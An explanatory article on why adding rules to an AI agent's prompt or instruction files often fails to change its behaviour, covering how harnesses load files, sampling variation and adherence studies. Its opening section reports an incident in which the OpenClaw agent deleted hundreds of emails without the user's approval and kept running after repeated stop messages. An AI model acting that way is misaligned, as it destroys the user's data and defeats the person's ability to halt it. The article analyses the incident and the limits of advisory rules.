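# Changing an AI agent's behaviour by editing its prompt, and why the change often fails to hold

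## What a prompt update is and what it leaves unchanged

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out tasks over many steps, such as sorting email or changing software. People often want an agent to work differently from now on, for example by asking before it deletes anything or running the tests before it saves a change. The easiest way to get this is to add the instruction to the prompt, the text that the model reads at the start of its work. This kind of edit, called a procedural update, takes a minute and needs no programming. It doesn't change the model itself, so any change in behaviour has to come from what the model does with the added text.

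### The OpenClaw deletions of February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, had been using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes orders through chat apps, for some weeks to tidy a small test inbox. In February 2026 she used it on her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent then deleted or archived several hundred emails. Her post about it had nearly 10 million views by early March, according to *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026).

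Yue posted a screenshot, which Willison (2026) describes, of the agent issuing one command after another to trash old mail, one of them under the comment "Nuclear option". Yue sent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm, the first asking what it was doing and the last reading "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands until she went to the computer and killed the processes.

The cause is less clear. Yue's explanation is that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a shorter summary, and that the summary lost her instruction. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* presents this as the established cause. It is plausible, but confirming it would require the text in the model's input when the deletions began, which a chat screenshot cannot show. A lost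 instruction also would not by itself explain why the agent continued despite her later messages. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that when someone suggested other instructions had made the agent too eager, Yue replied that she had already deleted every "be proactive" line she could find in its files, and that this was "the part I haven't figured out yet". That earlier edit to the agent's instructions had not prevented the deletions.

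Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered that she had told it not to act without approval. The reply began "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This is poor evidence for or against the compaction explanation, though it seems to contradict it. Her question restated the rule, so the model had the rule in its input when it answered and was likely to admit breaking it whether or not the original instruction had survived.

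The agent also reported that it had written a "hard rule" into its memory to show the plan, get explicit approval, and then execute. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* identifies the file as MEMORY.md and notes that text in it effectively survives compaction, whereas Yue's original instruction had existed only in the chat. How much else the new line changes depends on how an agent works.

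### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, write this as P(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎), the probability of token i given all the tokens before it. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities come from the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. Training sets these weights, and ordinary use doesn't change them. The model is also stateless, meaning that nothing carries over from one call to the next unless something outside the model adds it to the text again.

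That something is the harness, the ordinary software around the model, which assembles the model's input, runs tools and stores files. In a typical cycle, the harness sends the model a text, and the model produces a continuation that contains an action, such as a command to search an inbox. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. A language model run in such a loop is an agent, and one continuous run, from loading the instructions to stopping, is a session. The context window is all the text the model can read at one moment, including instructions, conversation and tool results. Its size is limited, and a large inbox can fill it quickly.

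Standing instructions normally come first in that text. The system prompt, which the developer usually writes, precedes the conversation. An instruction file is a text file that the harness loads into the context window in each session, such as CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, AGENTS.md for many other coding agents, or MEMORY.md. OpenClaw's *System prompt* describes in unusual detail how one harness does this. For every run, the program builds a prompt from fixed sections on topics such as tools, safety and the working folder, then appends the user's files, including MEMORY.md. By default, these files can total up to 60,000 characters, and Yue's hard rule is one line in them.

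### Three places for knowing how

Psychologists call knowledge of how to do something procedural memory. Sumers and colleagues applied the term to language agents, borrowing it from Soar, an older AI architecture that keeps if-then rules in its procedural memory. They illustrate such rules with a thermostat that turns the furnace on if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off. In each cycle, Soar checks which rules match the current situation, ranks the actions those rules propose and executes the best one. Soar can also add rules to this memory, which amounts to changing its own program.

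Sumers and colleagues described two forms of procedural memory in agents built on language models, the implicit knowledge in the model's weights and the explicit knowledge in the agent's code. They counted prompt templates as part of the code. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, later listed the prompt as a third component in its *Memory overview*. The three-part division is more useful here because editing the weights, the code or the prompt changes something different in each case.

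Further training, or fine-tuning, changes the model's weights and therefore the probabilities it assigns to any input, whether or not an instruction is in the context. It is expensive, and its effects are hard to confine. In *Learning to Remember*, a survey of memory mechanisms, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that knowledge stored in a model's parameters is harder to inspect and edit than text kept outside them, and that correcting it may require retraining.

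An edit to the harness code changes how the program handles the model's input and output. OpenClaw's developers made one within days of the incident. In the notes to a test release, OpenClaw (2026) listed new phrases that stop the agent, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that". The notes do not mention Yue, but both phrases match messages she had sent. When a user now sends one of them, the code halts the run, whatever the model would have produced next. The phrase must stand alone, however, and another of Yue's messages, "Stop don't do anything", is not among the examples in the notes.

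Editing the prompt changes only the model's input. The same weights compute a new output distribution from slightly different text. The added line may make a delete command far less probable, but no part of the program compares the next command with that line before running it. The word "memory" is misleading here, because a rule in Soar takes part in choosing an action because the program is built that way, while a sentence in MEMORY.md is just more input text. OpenClaw's documentation calls the safety guardrails in its system prompt "advisory", and its *Memory overview* adds that memory can preserve the terms of an approval but "does not enforce policy". Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* similarly describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration". Blocking an action regardless of the model's output requires an external check, meaning ordinary code outside the model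 that tests or stops the action. A setting that held every delete command until Yue confirmed it would have been such a check.

Text is a popular way to change an agent's behaviour because anyone can read, correct or delete it, and because, as Sumers and colleagues noted, storing language is cheaper and quicker than updating parameters. But they warned that writing to procedural memory is riskier than recording facts or events, since it can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions.

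### How common the practice is

According to LangChain, agents seldom change their own weights or code and more often change their own prompts. An older LangChain post, *Memory for agents*, described even prompt changes by agents as relatively uncommon. People write most instruction files, though, and the number of these files has grown quickly. In *The Exponential Rise of Agent Instruction Files*, Sharma (2026) searched the public projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, excluding copies and archived projects. On 27 November 2026 the search returned 1.4 million files named AGENTS.md, about 70 times as many as in August 2025. The number of projects is smaller because a large project may keep many such files (OpenAI's main project once held 88), and 719,000 projects had an AGENTS.md at the top level. The count for CLAUDE.md rose from 700,000 in September to 1.1 million in November.

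Of the 100 most-starred projects on GitHub, 52, including the Linux kernel, had at least one instruction file in November. However, OpenAI removed the top-level AGENTS.md from its own coding agent's project in September.

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 projects. The median file was 485 words long for Claude Code and about 335 for OpenAI's Codex, but one project's file had 329 lines in 74 sections. Three quarters of the files covered how to run tests, while only about 15% covered security. Developers mostly made frequent small additions to the files and seldom deleted anything. This fits Anthropic's suggestion to add to CLAUDE.md when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, though Yue's agent did so after a single mistake.

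Agents also write a growing share of this text. Sharma counted the recorded changes to instruction files in the 52 prominent projects, excluding one project that accounted for a quarter of the changes by AI. AI agents wrote or co-wrote 6% of the remaining changes in the last quarter of 2025 and 22% in October and November 2026. The true share is probably higher, since Sharma attributed changes to AI only when they declared an AI author.

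### What a written rule has to get through

A rule here is a single instruction that an observer can judge on its own, such as "get approval before deleting". A procedure is several rules that belong together, often as ordered or conditional steps. By these definitions, the "hard rule" in Yue's MEMORY.md is a three-step procedure. Five things have to go right for the procedure to make a lasting difference.

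1. The harness has to deliver the text. OpenClaw by default passes on at most 12,000 characters of any one file, and the sub-agents to which it hands parts of a task receive AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md but not MEMORY.md. In early 2026, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an agent opened MEMORY.md only because AGENTS.md instructed it to, so the delivery of one written rule hung on obedience to another.

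2. The model has to treat the situation as one that the rule covers. The hard rule came out of an episode with email. Whether it also applies to clearing a calendar, or to unsubscribing from a newsletter, is left to the model.

3. The rule has to outweigh whatever pulls the other way. A request to clean up an inbox is itself a pull towards deleting things. The system prompt that OpenClaw now builds contains another, a section headed "Execution Bias" with guidance to act at once on requests and continue until the work is done or blocked. Deleting the "be proactive" lines from one's own files does not touch it.

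4. The agent has to carry out the whole of it. If it shows a plan and then starts deleting without waiting for an answer, it has followed one step of three. It can also obtain approval for twenty messages and delete two hundred.

5. The agent has to do the same next time, with the next batch of mail and in the next session. Yue's earlier instruction had worked on the test inbox for weeks.

Someone who comes back to an empty inbox cannot tell which of these failed, and the remedies differ. Shortening an overlong MEMORY.md helps if the harness was cutting the rule off, but not if a sub-agent never receives the file. The usual measure, the adherence rate, is how often the agent follows a rule when it applies. An occasion counts as a success only if the rule gets through all of the first four stages, so the adherence rate cannot exceed the success rate at the weakest of those four.

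## Why following an instruction is a matter of probability

An agent that asked before deleting emails on Monday may delete them without asking on Tuesday, even with the same rule, model and harness. Often this is because the emails are different. But two runs on the same inbox can also differ, because a language model produces probabilities and software has to turn them into one text.

### From probabilities to an action

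The probabilities of the possible next tokens come from scores that the model computes, one for each token:

Pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. Lower temperatures concentrate the probability on the highest-scoring tokens. Sampling means drawing a token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 0, the software skips sampling and always takes the highest-scoring token.

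An added instruction changes the scores. Suppose an agent is about to write either a question to the user or a delete command, and without a rule the odds are 30 to 70 (the numbers are invented). At temperature 1, a rule that raises the question's score by 4 relative to the command's multiplies those odds by e⁴, or about 55, so the probability of asking rises from 30% to 96%. The agent still deletes without approval in about one case out of 25. Real decisions rarely depend on a single token. Many models write out some reasoning before they act, and each token of that reasoning shifts the probabilities of what follows.

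How much difference an instruction makes also depends on what the model would do without it. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents that serve simulated customers of a shop or an airline, with the company's policy as the system prompt. Removing the policy lowered the success rate of GPT-4o, then a leading model, from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, where the rules are intricate, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks. The retail rules are close to common sense, so the agent did most of what they required anyway. An agent's good behaviour with a rule in its prompt is therefore weak evidence that the rule caused it.

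### Why temperature 0 does not remove the variation

The same prompt can produce different outputs even at temperature 0, which in principle makes the output repeatable because identical scores give the same top token. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post, the AI company Thinking Machines sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

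The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 if the machine adds the first two numbers first, and as 0.1 if it starts with the last two. Thinking Machines found that the order varies because a server processes many users' requests together in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order of the additions. A common earlier explanation, that parallel processor cores finish in an unpredictable order, plays no part in ordinary text generation. The resulting differences in the scores are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical, though in a separate speed test an improved version of that software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

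Small differences like these grow in agents. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests. For one agent, pairs of runs first differed at a median of token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0, which is still very early in a run. In one pair at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were the same, but then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place. The second searched the whole folder and solved the problem.

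Temperature 0 can also make an agent worse. That same agent solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature 0, although another model did equally well at 0 and at its usual low setting. Users of reasoning models often cannot choose the temperature, because these models don't expose the setting (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*).

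An agent that always responded to the same input in the same way could still break its instructions. If it broke a rule on one inbox, it would break it the same way every time it processed that inbox, and tomorrow's inbox would be a new input on which nobody had tested it.

### Other words and other tasks

A reworded request is also a new input, so results can vary between wordings even without randomness. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* using IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose format requirements a program can check, such as "at least 400 words". They used a language model to write nine close variants of each prompt. Three rephrased it, three added a harmless extra requirement, and three slightly altered the requirement or the task, for instance to "around 450 words". A model earned credit for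 a prompt only if it passed the original and all nine variants.

GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it passed all ten versions for only 78.4% of them, a relative drop of 18.3%. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 61.8%, comes from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model whose score fell from 58.0% to 22.2%. Dong and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, so these figures mostly reflect differences between prompts rather than between runs. Rephrasing alone lowered scores the least. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of cases, compared with 86.5% for the versions with an extra requirement.

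Rabanser and colleagues tested how agents handle rewording by giving them five casual versions of each request, with typos and abbreviations. Most leading models performed almost as well on customer-service tasks, but several did much worse on GAIA, a benchmark of open-ended questions that require web browsing and work with files. The researchers suggest that a misreading does less harm when only a few actions are possible. An agent with free use of the web may spend many steps pursuing a slightly different question.

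A task's difficulty also affects how much identical runs vary. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, the variance of a single pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is one half and zero when p is 0 or 1. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026), a paper on research agents, similarly proposes that runs differ most at the edge of an agent's ability. Rabanser and colleagues did not find such a peak across GAIA's three difficulty levels. For most models, consistency rose or fell steadily as tasks got harder. This doesn't rule out a peak, because the same pattern would appear if all three levels lay on one side of a model's peak.

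Averages over many tasks hide much of this variation. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, GPT-5.4's overall success rate had a standard deviation of only 1.2 percentage points across three complete reruns. Chance gains on some tasks largely cancel losses on others, but this doesn't help someone who depends on one rule in one inbox.

### What repetition does to a good adherence rate

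If an agent follows a rule with probability p each time the rule applies, and the occasions are independent, it follows the rule on all n occasions with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.95 and n = 20, this is about 0.36.

| Adherence on each occasion | All 5 occasions | All 20 | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Even at 99.9%, an agent that handles 300 messages breaks the rule at least once in about a quarter of such inboxes.

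The formula's result depends heavily on whether occasions are independent. Two agents with the same 95% adherence rate can fail in different ways. One breaks the rule at random on 5% of occasions. The other follows it perfectly in 19 sessions out of 20, but in the twentieth the harness fails to deliver the rule and the agent breaks it every time. With 20 occasions in a session, the first agent completes 36% of its sessions without a violation and the second completes 95%, but the second agent's bad session contains 20 violations in a row. Yue's lost inbox resembles that pattern more than random violations.

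Independent trials are hard to get even in research. Kutomanov (2026) wanted to treat each use of a rule as a separate yes-or-no trial, so *Instruction Capacity* used rules that replace one word with another in meaningless text. For ordinary rules, pⁿ is a useful first estimate of how fast small failure rates add up, but it is a poor forecast for a particular agent unless someone knows how its failures cluster.

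### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures for repeated attempts at a whole task. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits work such as programming, where tests can identify a good attempt and the rest can be discarded. Pass^k, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the probability that all k attempts succeed. It is more relevant to a standing rule, because the user can't discard an attempt in which the agent has already deleted the mail.

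To estimate them, a tester runs a task n times and counts the successes, c. With C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the estimates for that task are:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs of a task, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five runs contain only successes, so pass^5 for that task is about 0.22. Every set contains at least one success, so pass@5 is 1. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

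On the retail tasks in τ-bench, GPT-4o succeeded 61.2% of the time on a single attempt, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. Raising the average to the eighth power gives 0.612⁸, or 2%, which is far too low because the 61.2% averages over tasks with different success rates. Suppose an agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and succeeds 20% of the time at the others. Its average is 60%, and 0.6⁸ is 1.7%, but its true pass^8 is about 50%, nearly all of it from the tasks it always succeeds at. In general, if p is the success rate on a task, the average of pᵏ is at least as large as the k-th power of the average p, and the two are equal only if every task has the same p. Using the average success rate in the same way overestimates pass@k.

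Bjarnason and colleagues measured both quantities for five attempts. The table sets their results beside what the average alone would predict.

| Model | One attempt | All five: measured | All five: predicted | At least one of five: measured | At least one of five: predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 15.5% | 0.5% | 52.9% | 88% |
| Devstral 2 | 63.5% | 49.1% | 10% | 76.2% | 99% |

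So agents are more reliable on some tasks, and more likely to fail on others, than their averages suggest. Still, the number of problems DeepSWE-preview solved in all five attempts was less than half the number it solved in a typical single attempt.

The τ-bench result is now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later checks found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. The simulated customer ran at temperature 1, so the agent also faced a somewhat different conversation each time. The score is an imperfect measure of adherence because it only compares the final database with the correct one. An agent that issued the right refund without the customer's confirmation, against the policy, could still pass. A successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), lets the customer act as well as talk, and reports that agents perform substantially worse when they also have to coordinate with the customer.

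More recently, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, on GAIA and on the 26 sound airline tasks, with five runs per task. Their consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Consistency was low for every model, and newer models were not reliably better on both benchmarks, even though their average success had risen considerably. Smaller models often matched or beat larger ones, but this is weaker praise than it seems because an agent that always fails scores as high as one that always succeeds.

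Rule-following improved more than consistency did. On the airline tasks, the newest models broke rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity, far less often, though this was judged by another language model.

It is less clear which parts of a run vary. In those experiments, agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), which covered 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks, found instead that agents picked the same tools in the same order but varied the details they passed to them. Its tasks did not include web browsing or coding, which may account for the difference. The variation in details had no significant effect on task success, but it matters more for a rule about deletion, where the detail that varies may be which messages to delete.

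### How many trials an update needs

Suppose someone adds a rule, tests it in 20 fresh sessions and sees no violations. An agent with a true failure rate of f passes that test with probability (1 − f)²⁰, which is 5% when f is 13.9%. So 20 clean sessions exclude only failure rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. After n clean sessions, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 clean sessions.

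Agents do break rules at rates low enough for a small test to miss. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays and gave them written rules about which data they could use and how. In the main experiment, 10 of 312 runs (3.2%) broke the rules. At that rate, a test of 20 runs has a 52% chance of showing no violations. The seven highest scores all came from runs that broke the rules. A tester who looked only at scores would have preferred those runs, so a test of a rule has to examine what the agent did.

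Showing that a new wording works better than the old one usually takes more runs still. For adherence rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of runs for each version is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). Detecting a rise from 60% to 80% takes about 80 runs per version, and a rise from 60% to 67% takes about 740. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. Large effects need far fewer runs, and a rule that takes an agent from almost never asking to almost always asking will show up within a handful.

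Comparisons based on only a few runs can easily give the wrong result. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. When they compared combinations using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimated that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting an improvement of 2 percentage points takes about nine runs per agent, but each of their runs covers 500 problems, so nine runs amount to 4,500 attempts.

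All of these numbers assume independent trials. Twenty emails in one session share a prompt and earlier text, and the agent may have lost the rule for all of them, so they may carry little more information than a single trial. Kutomanov cites work by Miller showing that, on some benchmarks with related questions, the correct margin of error is up to three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. Making up for a threefold difference would take about nine times as much data. New sessions with varied mail and wording give a better test than a long run through one inbox. Some sessions without the rule are also needed to show whether it makes any difference.

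Asking a model whether it will follow a prompt is no substitute for testing whether it does. Dong and colleagues had two small models rate their confidence that they would follow a given prompt, then checked whether the ratings distinguished the prompts the models followed from those they didn't. The models scored 0.55 and 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

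## Whether a new rule reaches the model and changes what it does

Over about a year, the developers of Optimum Codegen, a system of coding agents, wrote 31 rules, including how to handle failures and when to stop. In August 2026 they checked for the first time how many of these rules the model received, and found that it received only one. Sarajčić (2026) reports in *Check what your agent actually receives* that the agents had been working from a one-line system prompt, and that the other rules were in files the harness never passed on.

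### How rules get lost

The developers had set up two ways to load the rules, and both had broken. They had copied most rules into a definition file for each agent, which loads only when a script starts the agent under its role name. A rewritten script left out the name, so the agents ran on a short default prompt instead. A few other rules were loaded through an import, a line in CLAUDE.md that pulls in another file. In May a formatting tool inserted a backslash before an underscore in the file path, and the import stopped loading the file.

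Neither fault produced an error message. When ordinary code imports a missing file, the build fails, but an agent that lacks a rule keeps running and looks the same as one that ignores the rule. The team's automatic check on its instruction files only compared two of them with each other. It passed because they matched, although neither file was loading.

This is one team's account of its own system, so it doesn't show how common such losses are. But the official documentation for widely used coding agents describes many ways a rule can fail to reach the model. According to Anthropic, Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md files in the working folder and every folder above it when a session starts, but it loads a CLAUDE.md in a subfolder only once the agent reads or edits another file there. An import path that contains a space is cut off at the space unless the space has a backslash before it,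 and Claude Code doesn't import a path in quotation marks. If a user declines a project's imports from outside the working folder, those imports stay off and Claude Code doesn't ask again.

A file's name can also keep a rule from reaching the model. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the working folder or above it, and CLAUDE.local.md, a file for private notes, counts as a CLAUDE.md. If a developer puts one personal preference in CLAUDE.local.md, their agent can therefore stop reading the team's AGENTS.md, while colleagues' agents still read it.

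Size limits can also keep a new rule from reaching the model. Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25KB of MEMORY.md, whichever comes first, so it doesn't load a new rule at the bottom of a file that exceeds the limit. It does send the model an error when a write takes the file over the limit. For Codex, OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* gives a default limit of 32 KiB for all instruction files together. Codex adds a project's files from the top folder downwards and stops at the limit, so it leaves out the files closest to the work, which often hold the most specific rules.

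Sarajčić recommends putting a different meaningless string in each instruction file and asking the model to list every such string it can find. If one is missing from the answer, that file probably didn't reach the model. The team confirmed the broken import this way. Claude Code also has a command that lists the loaded files, and Codex keeps a log.

### Edits made during a session

A new rule may also reach the model late. According to an Anthropic help article, Claude Code doesn't reread CLAUDE.md on each turn. An edit made during a session takes effect when the user tells the harness to compact the conversation, opens the file through the memory menu, or starts a new session. Codex also assembles its instructions once per run, and OpenAI advises restarting it if they look out of date.

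The reason is largely cost. Most of the model's input stays the same from one step to the next, so providers save money by storing the results for that part, which is called prompt caching. A change near the beginning would force the provider to process everything after it again. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* discusses mid-session edits to CLAUDE.md. Nous Research, which makes the open-source Hermes Agent, also gives caching as a reason for keeping the system prompt stable during a session. Its agent checks each subfolder for instructions at most once per session.

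Someone who edits the file, sees no improvement and rewords the rule may be revising a sentence that the model hasn't read yet. Conversely, when the agent itself writes the new rule into the file, its command puts the rule's text in the conversation, so the agent may follow the rule for the rest of the session even if the file would never load in a new one. A new session is the proper test in both cases.

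### A marker rule in 1,650 sessions

A rule that reaches the model may still not change what it does. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested this with a rule that no agent would follow by accident. A line in CLAUDE.md required every new or changed function (a named block of program code) to begin with the comment "// @tracked", supposedly for an internal audit system. After each session, a program checked every function for the comment. The experiment covered five programming tasks, 1,650 Claude Code sessions and 16,050 functions, and mainly used the model Sonnet 4.6.

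Without the file, the agent marked 0 of 524 functions. With a 250-line file that had the rule near the top, it marked 67.7%. Three more sets of sessions without the file, on other models or another project, also produced no marked functions. This is unusually clear evidence that the written rule caused essentially all of the marking. Even with the rule, the agent left out the one-line comment in about a third of cases.

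McMillan then varied four features of the files that people often blame when a rule fails.

| What varied | Versions | Functions marked |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250, 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule | Line 2, 63, 128, 187, 250 | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files | One, two, four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in another file | Absent, present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

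None of these features had a detectable effect. For length and contradiction, the evidence favours no effect, since the data were about 10 and 19 times as probable, respectively, under no effect as under the alternative in McMillan's model. For position and number of files, the experiment found no clear difference but could have missed one. The largest measured drops were about 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so true drops of up to about 12 points remain possible. McMillan's claim that the experiment rules out effects above about 6 points is therefore too strong.

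The result for length conflicts with Anthropic's advice to keep CLAUDE.md under 200 lines. Anthropic says longer files reduce adherence but gives no figures. McMillan's longest file had 500 lines, so the advice may still be right for much longer files. The contradicting rule was also fairly indirect, since it banned ordinary comments inside functions but did not mention the marker.

The task affected adherence far more than the file did. The agent marked 84.4% of functions when it built a button, 82.6% for a small status page, 72.7% for a login system and 71.3% for an analytics dashboard, but only 45.1% when it reorganised an existing sidebar. The sidebar was the only task that involved modifying old code, and it differed from the others in several ways, so its low figure is not good evidence that agents neglect rules when they modify old code. Adherence was also 11 points lower on a second,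 larger project. Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, marked 54.9% of functions, compared with 67.7% for Sonnet 4.6 under the same conditions. The newer Opus 4.7 reached 82.0%, but it ran on a different version of Claude Code with extra reasoning switched on, and in a quarter of its sessions it asked a question instead of writing code.

McMillan also noticed that adherence fell within sessions. On average, each additional function lowered the odds of a marker by about 5.6%. At that rate, adherence would fall from 70% to about 57% after ten more functions. McMillan had not planned this analysis and calls it exploratory. The decline also varied widely by task. The odds fell by about 17% per function on the dashboard task and by 4.5% on the sidebar task, while the login task had no overall downward trend. On the dashboard task, the share of marked functions in component files (reusable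 pieces of the interface) fell from 98% among the first three functions of a session to 14% from the sixteenth on, but it stayed high throughout in page and layout files.

In sessions where the agent omitted the marker at least once, the first omission typically came at the fourth function. The agent still marked 55% of the functions after that, so it had not simply forgotten the rule at some point. Because no agent wrote the marker without the file, a single marked function is good evidence that the model had received the rule. The later omissions were failures to apply it.

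Long tasks make such lapses almost certain, which is consistent with the earlier formula pⁿ. McMillan found at least one unmarked function in 756 of the 1,150 main sessions with the file. The two smallest tasks, which usually involved a single function, can account for at most 82 of those sessions, so at least 674 of the 690 sessions on the three larger tasks contained an unmarked function.

### What a trivial rule can show

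The marker works well as a measure because it is simple. A program can check it without judgement, the agent can hardly misunderstand it, and it applies to every function. Adding it also barely affects the agent's other work. Once McMillan accounted for the task, sessions with more markers passed neither more nor fewer of the project's tests.

For the same reasons, 67.7% is not an estimate of how often agents follow rules in general. Adherence could be lower for a rule such as "get approval before deleting", because the agent must recognise a deletion, stop and wait, all of which work against finishing the job. It could also be higher, because a model may treat a deletion as more serious than a missing comment. McMillan tested only one wording, and each session was a single request with no follow-up from a user. An adherence rate from one project is a poor guide to the rate in another. The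 comparison with and without the file and the large differences between tasks and models carry over better.

### Rules in real projects

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of rules, using public projects on GitHub. The researchers collected 621 versions of instruction files and 6,541 commits (saved changes to a project) that agents made while those versions were in force. A language model extracted the rules from the files. For each rule that left visible traces in the project's files, another model wrote small programs to check whether a commit complied. The researchers kept a check only if it passed at least two automatically generated test cases and a second, independently written program largely agreed with it.

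The models found 14,902 candidate instructions, of which 6,552 were specific enough and could be checked from the saved files. A rule like "run the linter" (a tool that checks code style) could not be checked, because the files don't show whether the agent ran it. Only 2,053 rules had both a usable check and at least one commit to which they applied.

The average adherence rate across these rules was 59.8%. But agents followed 54.4% of the rules in every commit checked, 37.3% in none, and only 8.3% in some.

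An average near 60% suggests that following a written rule is a slightly weighted coin flip. The split contradicts this. If agents followed every rule with the same probability p, and the occasions were independent, the share of rules with mixed results after n commits would be:

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.6 and three commits, the median number per rule, the chance of a mixed result is 1 − 0.216 − 0.064, or 72%. Some rules had only one commit, which can't give a mixed result, so the expected share over all rules is lower. The table accounts for this by using the numbers of rules with one, two, at least three and at least five commits.

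| Rules included | Number of rules | Mixed results found | Mixed results expected from a 60% coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,053 | 8.3% | At least 56% |
| At least 3 commits | 1,144 | 12.7% | At least 85% |
| At least 5 commits | 819 | 13.8% | At least 91% |

Agents comply with some rules far more often than others, so the average describes few rules well. The true rates may be less extreme than the measured 0% and 100%, because a rule tested on only a few commits can easily get a perfect score by chance. A rule that agents follow 90% of the time has a 73% chance of a perfect record over three commits. More than a quarter of the rules had just one commit and could only score 0% or 100%. But mixed results remained rare even among rules with at least five commits, as the last row of the table shows, which is the best evidence that small samples don't fully explain the pattern.

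Faulty checks are a more serious problem. One of the researchers examined 94 checks by hand and found that 67 (71.3%) correctly tested what the rule required. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the instruction file, such as a particular file name, as a requirement. A check with this fault tends to fail every commit, however well the agent behaved, which pushes the rule's score towards 0%. Other checks reported compliance whenever they found no evidence of a violation, so they could pass commits that had nothing to do with the rule and push its score towards 100%.

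If 28.7% of the checks were faulty and never gave mixed results, all the mixed results would come from correct checks. Among rules with at least five commits, the share of correct checks with mixed results would then be about 19%, compared with 13.8% for all checks. That is still far below 91%, so faulty checks alone can't make the results fit the coin-flip reading.

The checks also covered the whole of each changed file, including what was there before the agent's edit, and this weakness is harder to correct for. An old violation could count against the agent every time it changed the file, which would make the results look more consistent than the agent's behaviour was.

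Voria and colleagues also did not observe the same agents without the rules. A rule that an agent always follows may describe what it would have done anyway, as with τ-bench's common-sense retail policies. The 54.4% therefore measures agreement between rules and behaviour, and the share of rules that changed behaviour is unknown.

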